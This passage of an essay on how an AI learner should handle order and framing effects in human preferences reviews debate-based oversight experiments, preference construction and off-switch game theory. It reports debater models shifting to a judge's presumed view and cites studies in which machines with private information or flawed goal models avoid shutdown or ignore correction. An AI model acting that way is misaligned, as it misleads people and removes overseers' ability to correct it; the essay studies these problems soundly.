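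Some variations in the crossed design fit the rule more easily than others. Most people would accept that it should make no difference which of two independent arguments they hear first, or which option is on the left. They might object if one argument was a reply to the other and made no sense before it. Uneven sets of arguments need more care, because nobody would agree that leaving out a good argument should make no difference. When an extra argument brings a new reason, the learner should give more weight to the answer that took it into account. When it only rewords an earlier one, the person can reasonably say that it should have had no effect.

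Asking people which variations should matter brings back the regress that Bernheim and Rangel described. Someone who knows that one order favours the option they chose has a motive to call that order the proper one. The learner can weaken this motive by asking in general terms before the person chooses, and by wording the question in more than one way. People may also agree that screen position is irrelevant far more readily than they agree about gambles.

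The hundred lottery tickets are a difficult case for the rule. Savage thought the table of tickets revealed what he wanted, so he would not have accepted it as just one of several equally good presentations. A defender of the Allais pattern could reply that dividing a guaranteed million into tickets hides the guarantee. The facts are the same in both presentations, but each side would deny that the difference between them is irrelevant. A learner following the rule therefore could not count Savage's reversal as procedure uncertainty without first asking him.

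## Can opposed advocates give a balanced hearing?

A designer who writes the arguments for both sides of a choice also decides how strong each side will look. Courts avoid this by giving each side its own advocate, and AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement with AI systems as the advocates. To find out what Maria prefers, a learner could have one system argue for the safe option and another for the risky one. Whether that gives her a balanced hearing depends partly on what "balanced" means.

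### Four kinds of balance

A hearing can give the two sides equal length, an equal number of arguments, arguments of equal persuasive force, or an equal chance to make their best case. These aims conflict even in the Allais problems. The appeal of certainty fits in one sentence: with a million guaranteed, why accept any risk of leaving with nothing? Savage's reply needs the table of a hundred tickets and an explanation of why most of them don't affect the choice. A designer who insists on equal length must either cut Savage's argument until it stops making sense or pad the argument for certainty. If each side gets one argument instead, Savage's side takes up much more of the hearing.

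Making both sides equally persuasive can hide which one has the better reasons, as in the example of the glass of bleach. The remaining option is to give each side an equal chance to make its best case, which requires equally capable advocates, enough time and the chance to reply. Opposed advocates are best suited to this kind of balance, but any word limit again holds both sides to the same length, which may hurt the side whose case takes longer to explain.

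### A game designed to find the truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

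Their main example is a question about preferences, namely where someone should go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, suggest Alaska and Bali respectively, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

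Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If both are arguing as well as possible, that line is evidence about all the others they could have followed. Similarly, a novice who can only count the final score of a game of Go can learn from that score which of two experts is probably stronger.

The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy is to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still depends on a similar idea, that good performance in debate implies that a system is mostly honest.

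### Preferences without an answer key

The passport dispute fits this defence well. Alice's claim is either true or false, and correcting it helps the person get the holiday they want. But if the debaters agree on every fact and disagree only about whether warm beaches matter more than mountains, neither is lying, so neither has the handicap that is supposed to make liars lose. Savage and Allais could likewise agree on the odds and prizes and still disagree about whether certainty deserves extra weight.

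The holiday example also assumes that the judge can already rank any two destinations. Alice then has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob would name a better one and win. Maria has no such fixed ranking, since hers reverses with the order of the arguments. Using the game with her would mean assuming the ranking that the learner is trying to find out.

Some of the rules also suit facts better than preferences. A debater can win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others are sound. One bad step can ruin a proof, but someone with five reasons to visit Bali may still want to go if one of them turns out to be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater summarise all the evidence while the opponent challenges any part of the summary. They expect this to work when considerations combine as simply as numbers in a sum, and are less sure about other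 cases.

Debaters may also choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one so that neither has to lie. In a hearing about preferences, this could leave one option without an advocate. The danger is greatest if the debaters can guess what the person wants to hear, so a learner should assign each debater a side.

Two other features of the game are more useful to a learner. Alice may argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob must then name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. A debate can therefore end without a ranking. But Irving and colleagues warn that debate would be useless if a debater could always win by pleading ignorance.

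They also say that if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, debate isn't working. They suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion at several points. For a learner, this would be a finding about the person. Suppose that 70% of people choose the safe option after one round in one order, and 30% after one round in the other. If the gap shrinks from 40 points to 5 over the next three rounds, further argument has removed most of the order effect. If it stays at 40, the learner should keep it as procedure uncertainty. (Asking repeatedly may itself change the order effect, so some people should answer only at the end.)

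### One advocate or two

The best recent test of debate with human judges uses factual questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Each person saw two statements about a scientific or technological subject and picked the one they thought was true. In one pair, the first statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second said that it gave up researching them because they weren't viable.

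Some people then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement over three rounds, in up to 100 words per round. Other people questioned a single copy, which defended either the true statement or the false one. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. People in both groups then chose again between the original statements.

| | Two advocates | One advocate |
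|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then switched | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then switched | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The single advocate changed more minds, but people abandoned true statements about as readily as false ones. With two advocates, fewer people switched, and most of those who did ended up right. Random switching would not explain this, because people who started out right would have switched about as often as those who started out wrong.

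The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, since this group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other judges. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54% before the discussion began. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes, however, that earlier experiments with short debates of one or two turns produced no significant improvement on questions about a text.

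The comparison with a single advocate is also imperfect, because people could question that advocate but could only read the debate. Even so, the result is a warning for value learning. People who heard one advocate reconsidered, often changed their minds and became much more confident, but they were no more accurate. If the question had been about their preferences, the learner would have had no way to tell that the hearing had gone wrong.

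Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions for a related reason. They could have measured whether debate changed people's minds on them, but a change of mind would not have shown better judgment.

Their work also shows why equal persuasive force is hard to define. They instructed language models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each subject, then had them judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when it started with the correct belief, but fell from 17% to 6% when it started with the mistaken one. The models were partly playing a role, so people may not react this way. If they do, arguments that a designer has made equally persuasive to one audience could be lopsided for another.

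### Advocates with opinions of their own

An earlier experiment did use subjective questions, though with an AI judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated 145 questions, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The researchers started with 300 questions but dropped more than half because at least one model changed its position when they reworded the question. The results therefore cover only questions on which all four models kept the same position after rewording.

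When the models could choose a side and the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with those opinions, the models often defended the judge's view instead. Without such a description, they seldom switched.

All four models won more often when defending positions they already held. But when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without knowing who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's own opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. An advocate's best case might therefore mean the case most likely to win or the case with the best arguments, and these can differ.

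The judge may explain part of this. It chose the same side in 78 to 86% of repeated hearings on a question, whichever models were debating. The researchers did not measure the judge's opinions beforehand, so it may have shared many of the debaters' views. Debaters defending their own opinions would then have won more often even if they had argued no better. Whatever the cause, a learner that uses one model to argue both sides can't assume that the two sides have equally effective advocates.

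### Does the first or the last speaker gain?

The 2025 experiment also compared two debate formats. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing what the other is writing. In a turn-by-turn debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and has the last word. The second speaker won clearly more than half of the turn-by-turn debates in five of the six pairings of models.

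When advocates write simultaneously, neither gets an extra chance to reply, but the judge still has to read one argument before the other. Carro and colleagues (2026) showed judge models each simultaneous debate in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The even smaller Gemma 3 4B was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. Both models therefore chose whichever argument came first about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, showed no clear effect of order.

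People also seemed to favour the first speaker in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. (The study's main finding was that rhetoric can move judgments towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right.)

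This evidence for an order effect is weaker than it would seem from the number of people, because there were only four stories. The correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If order made no difference and the stories varied in difficulty, the two easiest would still have the same speaking order one time in three.

Six language models judged the plain version of each debate, which gives a rough check on difficulty. They were right in 5 of 12 cases when the correct side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so the stories in which the correct side went first were not obviously easier, at least for language models. But the samples are tiny, and the models may have had their own order bias.

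| Debate | Judge | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn, subjective questions (Carro and colleagues, 2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Second speaker |
| Simultaneous, factual questions (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B | First argument |
| Simultaneous, factual questions (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Neither, clearly |
| Turn by turn, detective stories (Liu and colleagues) | People | First speaker, probably |

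Irving and colleagues anticipated that speaking order might matter. One of their remedies comes from Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points as compensation. A debate designer could similarly add a fixed number of points to the disadvantaged side's score. But a designer who set this bonus using the 2025 experiment would give it to the first speaker. With Llama or Gemma as the judge, the bonus would enlarge the advantage that the first argument already had.

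The table doesn't show why the direction changes, because the format, the questions and the judge all vary. Psychological models of order effects also predict both directions, depending on how people receive the arguments and when they answer. The learner therefore has to measure the effect of order with the format, the kind of question and the people it will use.

### What swapping can fix

Irving and colleagues also suggest simultaneous statements and a second debate with the speaking order reversed. Reversing the order reveals an order effect, but averaging the two verdicts need not produce a good answer. Llama was right 74% of the time before reading any debate and 63% of the time afterwards, averaged over both orders. Gemma's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, and only this drop was statistically significant.

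Reversing the order is also harder in a turn-by-turn debate. The second speaker's statements respond to the first speaker's, so they would make no sense if the judge read them first. The debaters therefore have to hold a new debate, which may raise different arguments. Any change in the verdict could then come from the different arguments, the order, or both.

Having the debaters swap sides corrects for differences in skill. Suppose Maria would rate the safe option 50 out of 100 after hearing two equally skilled debaters, but one debater is skilled enough to shift her rating 10 points toward whichever side it argues. She will rate the safe option 60 when that debater argues for it and 40 when that debater argues for the risky one, for an average of 50.

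But suppose the debaters are equally skilled and both believe in the sure-thing principle. If that makes each of them 10 points more persuasive when following Savage than when following Allais, the advantage stays with Savage's side however often they exchange places. The learner would see a consistent result and might mistake it for Maria's settled view. Using different models helps only if their opinions differ, so the learner should look for at least one advocate that finds Allais's side convincing. (It shouldn't be free to pick the advocates if it has something to gain from one of the answers.)

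A side might also keep winning because it has the better reasons, and swapping the advocates can't distinguish this from a weakness they all share. If new advocates who believe in the losing side do no better, it becomes more likely that the winning side has the better reasons.

Swapping cannot produce an argument that neither debater thinks of. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same underlying model for both debaters so that neither can overpower the other, but this also gives them the same blind spots. If neither debater knows that passports take weeks to arrive, the person may choose Bali in every version of the debate and be unable to go.

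Debaters may also leave out an argument they do know, because it would help neither of them. In the holiday example, Hawaii is both warm and in the United States, so it might suit the person better than Bali or Alaska. But Alice would lose by switching to it halfway through, and Bob has no reason to mention it. When a learner assigns one advocate to each of two options, nobody is responsible for pointing out a third or suggesting that the person wait.

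The person can fill some of these gaps. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could ask the debaters questions and make specific requests. A learner could let the person do the same, and ask them before the final choice whether anything important was missing. It could also add a third system whose only task is to find reasons the advocates have left out, whichever option those reasons favour.

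Questions make hearings harder to compare, because two people who ask different things go through different procedures. The learner should therefore record any new reason that comes up and include it in later hearings in both orders. Its estimate of procedure uncertainty should include only the disagreement between orders that remains once everyone has heard the same reasons.

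## Is there a preference to be uncertain about?

The methods described so far treat disagreement between procedures as uncertainty about what a person prefers, which assumes that the person has a preference. If Maria prefers neither option until somebody starts asking, her preference before then is indeterminate rather than unknown. A learner that assigns a 50% probability to her preferring safety isn't missing any information, because there is no fact about which option she prefers.

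In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic retells a story by Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Tversky and Thaler matched each umpire to a view of values. A value may be like a body temperature, which people report as best they can and sometimes get wrong, or like the multiplication table, which they simply know, or it may come into being only when someone asks about it.

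The experiments are strong evidence against the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table, because the order of two arguments can change people's choices but wouldn't change their answer to seven times eight. The experiments don't rule out the story's other two views, that people perceive their existing preferences imperfectly or that they construct preferences when asked. They also don't rule out a view missing from the umpire story, that some procedures reveal preferences more accurately and the rest should be ignored.

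### A fixed preference, badly measured

*Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, describes the body-temperature view as an article of faith among researchers. On this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and careful questioning brings those opinions out.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a medical application that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, and the answers conflict. Bleichrodt and his co-authors attribute the conflict to the survey, which they consider an imperfect measure of the patient's values. They estimate how strongly the patient's answers distort probabilities and overweight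 losses, then work out what the patient would have chosen without these distortions.

This approach is plainly right for some choices. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues agree that such choices are mistakes, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But these options can be ranked by price, independently of anyone's judgement, and most choices have no such ranking.

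In one of Slovic's examples, he and Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both gain 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

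Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced nearly two-thirds of such reversals to people pricing the long shot above the amount of cash they would take instead of it in a straight choice. People asked for a price probably start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. As Slovic points out, though, "overpricing" means only that the price and the choice disagree, and the choice could be the biased one. There is no independent measure of the bet's value to check them against.

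### Keeping only the good answers

Another view is that a learner should give some conflicting answers no weight, rather than spread its estimate over all of them. Many behavioural economists take this view, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, want to set aside decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. If only one of four procedures comes close to those conditions, averaging in the other three answers makes the estimate worse. Bernheim and Rangel apply the same idea more cautiously by removing choices based on a misunderstanding.

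Infante and colleagues accept that people's choices conflict but deny that the conflict always reveals a mistake. In one experiment, the median price for a mug was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also ask how a person without the usual limitations would choose. Joe picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts settle which is better for him, he will choose it however the food is displayed. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever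 is more prominent, as Joe does. If rationality required a ranking of every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up the missing preference, and there is no reason to think that Joe had it all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent. Defenders of purification reply that they don't need one. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar harms it and regrets every binge, her other attitudes show that eating the cake is a mistake, whatever mental process led to it. This reply is good when a person's other attitudes clearly favour one option, but it is less useful for the Allais problems, because taking the safe option twice and taking the risky option twice are equally consistent.

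The doctor's method has a similar weakness. Applied to the Allais pattern, it would treat people as having misjudged the odds, because they choose as if they had. But they read the odds in the question and could repeat them correctly.

### What would a fully informed person want?

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to define a person's good as what that person would want with full information. In 1979, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Both accounts work only if full information leads to one result.

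David Velleman objected in 1988 that facts have to be presented to a person in some form. A description, a picture and a story can convey the same facts but leave someone wanting different things, and the facts don't determine which form is best.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that comparing two lives properly might require knowing what each is like from the inside, but that living one first would change the experience of the other. Someone who has already lived in a modern city cannot then find out what it is like to grow up Amish without knowing the alternatives. Erasing the person's memory between the two lives only postpones the problem, since both memories have to return before the person can compare them. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people take from an experience depends on the kind of person they already are. Acquiring so much information could change someone so thoroughly that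 the resulting person's judgments would have little authority for the original person.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what could make one route to an ideal self better than another. He imagines a robot whose goal is written in a particular place in its program, so its designers could make it far smarter and better informed without changing that goal. People have no such place, so nobody can check whether a procedure has preserved their values or replaced them. Suppose a novel with no false statements or logical errors turns most of its readers, including committed altruists, into egoists. The altruists would consider this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards.

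Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among procedures, and finds problems with each:

- The facts could decide. But knowing everything about the world does not tell a person how to weigh conflicting values, or which methods of reflection to trust.
- The person's present attitudes could decide. But people are also unsure how they should reflect, and this approach would make their current opinion on that question immune to correction.
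- The attitudes of the ideal self could decide. But the choice of procedure determines who the ideal self is, and many procedures, including brainwashing, would produce someone who approves of them.

He allows that different procedures might converge. Even if they don't, the resulting selves could agree on a great deal. For example, he thinks none of his own plausible ideal selves would devote their resources to eating bricks. Such agreement would support confidence about some preferences while leaving others open.

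### A preference built by the asking

Slovic argues that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar choices construct their preferences rather than retrieve existing ones. They might start from a convenient number, ignore what the options share, or rely on the most important attribute. Different procedures encourage different methods. In one study, people chose between two highway safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

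Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to derive specific preferences from more basic values. Someone may care firmly about both lives and public money without ever having decided how much public money saving a life is worth.

Slovic also describes surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect wetlands or improve air quality. He and two colleagues recommended that their designers work as architects, who help people build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. A learner that followed this advice would no longer be estimating a preference that existed before it asked.

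Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. In 1950, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when that question came first. Among those first asked about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people would have answered differently had the order been reversed. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask for these people's real opinion. Most of them probably held loose versions of both press freedom and nationalism, and the first question brought one of the two to mind.

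He adds that any method of making such values precise involves a value judgement. In his example, whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals what they truly want depends on how much authority they want their drunken selves to have, and they will probably decide this when sober.

The evidence for construction is strong, but construction does not imply indeterminacy. Most people have to work out 17 times 24 on the spot, and different shortcuts may give them different answers, yet only one is correct. A person's basic values might likewise settle a choice that they have never worked out. There would then be an answer that neither the learner nor the person knows. The case for indeterminacy also requires that basic values leave some choices open even after careful thought. SuperReasoner's cake and fruit example is meant to show that this is possible, but it can't show how often it happens.

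### Can one spread serve every view?

A learner might be able to avoid this dispute by treating the spread as a modelling convenience. Infante and colleagues allow something similar. Economists who map unemployment have to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others none. The choice is partly arbitrary, but the map can still be useful. A doctor could likewise adjust a patient's conflicting answers to fit a model, provided the doctor did not claim to have found the patient's hidden preferences.

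How well this works depends on what the spread represents. A forecast of the person's answer under another reasonable procedure can be tested whichever view is right, but an estimate of the preference itself assumes that the preference exists. The difference shows up in the earlier example of a 50/50 chance of $100, where four procedures produced average values from $30 to $50. Suppose the learner tries many more procedures and finds their results just as spread out.

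| 95% interval | 4 procedures | 100 procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble to the person, if procedure effects cancel | $40 ± 15 | $40 ± 2 |
| Average answer under one further procedure | $40 ± 34 | $40 ± 19 |

The interval in the first row would shrink just as much if the person had no preference, leaving the learner very confident in its estimate of something that doesn't exist. The forecast stops narrowing once the learner knows how much procedures vary, so only the forecast can serve as a bookkeeping device on all three views.

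Asking more questions should therefore reduce ignorance but not necessarily indeterminacy. Suppose Maria has a preference, and each new procedure has an independent 70% chance of leading her to it. After 25 procedures, there is about a 98% chance that most of her answers match that preference. If she has no preference and half of all reasonable procedures lead her to each option, her answers will stay close to an even split no matter how many procedures the learner tries.

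Neither result settles the question. An even split could also mean that Maria has a preference but the procedures are too poor to reveal it. Agreement could mean that the procedures share a bias, or that the questioning gave her a preference she did not have before. A learner needs other evidence to distinguish these possibilities.

### Time and endorsement

Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point. The shifts had disappeared after a week in one experiment and after only 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the return also suggests that something more stable lay underneath, as the measurement view predicts. Both could be true if people build temporary preferences on top of lasting values.

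Convergence under pressure is weaker evidence that people had a preference to begin with. Slovic reports that the reversals between choosing and pricing persisted despite larger stakes and determined efforts by economists to remove them. The reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who lose money whenever their answers conflict have good reason to make them agree, whether or not they already had a preference.

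Another sign is whether people endorse one procedure over another. If Maria says that hearing the case for risk first gave her a clearer view, whichever order she has just heard, that supports keeping the answer she gave after hearing it first and discarding the other. If she favours whichever order she heard most recently, each procedure just produces someone who approves of it, as Carlsmith warned. We can't tell which case applies to Savage from his approval of his table of lottery tickets, because he gave it after the table had changed his mind.

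A person can compare two procedures only if they know that both exist. *The view from Manywhere* (2024), by Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, treats this awareness as valuable in itself. It proposes that when preferences depend on context, a situation is better when people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could have faced the choice. Showing Maria her answers under both orders would improve her situation by this standard, even if she still could not choose between them.

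### An experiment on people who cannot rank their options

People who have no preference may also be willing to let chance decide. But people randomise for other reasons too. They may be indifferent or want to hedge, as an investor does by splitting money between two shares.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each shape, they stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would take a lottery instead of the bet, and they could give a range rather than a single figure. If the computer drew a lottery inside the range, a coin flip decided between the lottery and the bet. Finally, they chose a shape to bet on or let chance choose, at odds they set.

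Some combinations of answers are impossible for anyone who can rank all the options, even someone who likes to hedge. Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55% for both shapes, and consider a lottery with a 54% chance of winning.

1. The lottery is inside the range for the left shape, so the student would rather flip a coin between the lottery and a bet on the left than simply take the lottery.
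2. The same is true of the right shape.
3. Someone who ranks all the options and likes hedging should therefore find an even mixture of those two coin flips at least as good as the lottery.
4. Half the time, this mixture gives the 54% lottery. The other half, it gives a bet on a shape picked at random, which wins 50% of the time. The overall chance of winning is 52%.

The student would be accepting a 52% chance of the prize when a 54% chance was available. If the student wants to win, no complete ranking can explain this, so they most likely could not rank the bets against the lottery.

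Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their answers did not fit any complete ranking, even one that allowed for hedging. They left the choice between the shapes to chance in 63% of all rounds, for several reasons.

| Likely reason for letting chance choose | Share of those rounds |
|---|---|
| Indifference | 32% |
| Consistent with hedging | 38% |
| Neither, which suggests an inability to rank | 30% |

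A learner that took every request for a coin flip as a sign of missing preferences would therefore lack good evidence about 70% of the time. But the other 30% is a minimum, because someone who could not rank the options might still give answers that happened to fit a complete ranking.

The type of comparison also mattered. Students were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles (58% and 55% correct). With the squares, half of them gave exactly 50% for both bets, which indicates indifference, and 32% gave a range. With the rectangles, where they had to combine two lengths, only 18% gave 50% for both and 54% gave a range. If the same is true of values, people should find it hardest to rank options that differ in several respects, as the options in most important choices do.

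But the experiment tested beliefs, not values. Every student wanted to win, and one shape really was larger, as a ruler would have shown, so one bet was better even when the student could not rank them. A person's inability to rank two options can therefore come from ignorance, and behaviour that reveals this inability does not prove that there is no fact about which is better.

Experiments closer to Maria's choice leave more explanations open. In one that Halevy and colleagues review, Agranov and Ortoleva let people give ranges for gambles with known odds, where the difficulty was more likely to be about taste. Many gave wide ranges, but either hedging or an inability to rank the gambles could explain this. Other researchers have found that people who had to choose were more inconsistent than people who could put off the choice, as one would expect if some of them had no preference. But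 people may also put off a choice to keep their options open or to learn more about what they want. Nielsen and Rigotti let people hand the choice to an algorithm instead, though people who wanted to randomise could not train it to do so.

All of these tests look for hesitation at the time of the choice, and Maria doesn't hesitate. She chooses firmly after hearing the arguments in either order and would probably refuse a coin flip, so she would appear to have a complete ranking each time, but the second ranking would reverse the first. A learner would find out more by showing her that her answers conflict, then offering her the coin flip or the chance to wait. If she then picked the same option whichever order she had heard last, that would suggest she had a preference and one of the orders had hidden it. If she asked for the coin, and still wanted it after a modest addition to either prize,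 she probably wouldn't be indifferent. She might want to hedge, or she might have no preference for the learner to find.

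## What should an AI system do with this uncertainty?

Suppose an AI assistant is considering an action that is worth 10 points to the user if they want it and −12 if they don't. It can act, do nothing, or ask first. Asking takes 2 points' worth of the user's time, and we assume for now that the answer settles whether they want the action. If p is the assistant's confidence that the user wants the action, acting is worth 10p − 12(1 − p) on average. Asking is worth 10p − 2, because the assistant goes ahead only if the user says yes.

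| Confidence that the user wants it | Act | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Asking protects the user from a loss of 12, so it is worth 2 points whenever the chance of that loss is more than one in six. The assistant should therefore act if its confidence is above 83% and ask if it is lower. (Below 20%, even asking isn't worth the trouble.)

An assistant that mistakes procedure effects for noise will often act when it should ask the person first. In the earlier example of a 50/50 chance of $100, one learner pooled all the answers and valued the gamble at $40 ± 4.7, while another allowed for differences between procedures and valued it at $40 ± 15. If somebody offers $44 for the gamble, the first learner will put the probability that the person should sell at about 95%, and the second at about 77%. With the payoffs above, the first would sell without asking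 and the second would ask, although both have the same data and best guess.

### Why uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

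They also calculated the size of this incentive. For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is

σ² × (how steeply the person's approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot).

The formula implies that checking with someone who always decides correctly before selling the gamble for $44 is worth less than 4 cents to the learner that pooled the answers and more than 50 cents to the other. If a question takes 10 cents' worth of the person's attention, only the second learner will ask it.

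The width of the range matters here only because the learner can ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine that can't learn more about its goal would behave the same if it replaced a range of possible values with their average. Both learners expect selling to gain the person $4, so both would sell if they couldn't ask.

In their simulations, the robot was most useful when the spread of its estimate matched the evidence. Overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, but if it is too uncertain, it keeps asking about things it should know. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore need an accurate estimate of the uncertainty, which requires measuring procedure effects instead of adding an arbitrary safety margin.

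### If the answer may be wrong

The guarantee that the robot will wait depends on the person's answer being right. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel, and that treats every value from −10 to 90 for the booking as equally likely. On average, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading, booking outright is better, because the assistant would lose more by wrongly cancelling good bookings than it would save by avoiding bad ones.

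When an assistant is less sure what the user wants, asking remains the better choice even if many more answers are misleading. If the booking in the example could instead be worth anything from −40 to 60, the assistant is only 60% sure that the user wants it. Booking without asking is then worth 10 on average, and asking is worth 18 if answers are never misleading. By the same calculation as before, asking remains better until about 31% of answers are misleading. If misleading answers were as common as changed answers were on the controversial kidney pairs (10 to 18%), the assistant that is 90% sure would book without asking, while the one that is 60% sure would still ask.

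Neth's assistant has to obey the answer it receives. If it could ignore the answer, it would lose nothing by asking, but the user would no longer control it. Neth concludes that, despite the argument for deference, designers still need to worry about the machine's initial beliefs.

A mistake in the machine's model of people's goals can remove its incentive to follow their instructions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's sign error makes an action that might be worth −50 look good to the machine in every case it considers, so no instruction can change its assessment. A learner that leaves procedure effects out of its model has a milder version of this problem, because further answers to questions asked in the same order only make it more certain.

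Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot disobeys too often when its model omits something the person cares about, and errs towards obedience when its model includes irrelevant features. They studied features of people's goals, but the same reasoning suggests that a learner should allow for procedure effects even where they may turn out to be zero. They also show that when people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model does better by acting on what it infers they want than by following every order. For example, a car does better if it stops a child from accidentally switching it to manual driving.

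*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine with private information will sometimes do best to avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less.

### Choosing between conflicting answers

Maria will give a firm answer whichever order she hears the arguments in, but her answer reverses with the order. An assistant that asks her in both orders loses 4 points and gets one yes and one no, so it still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

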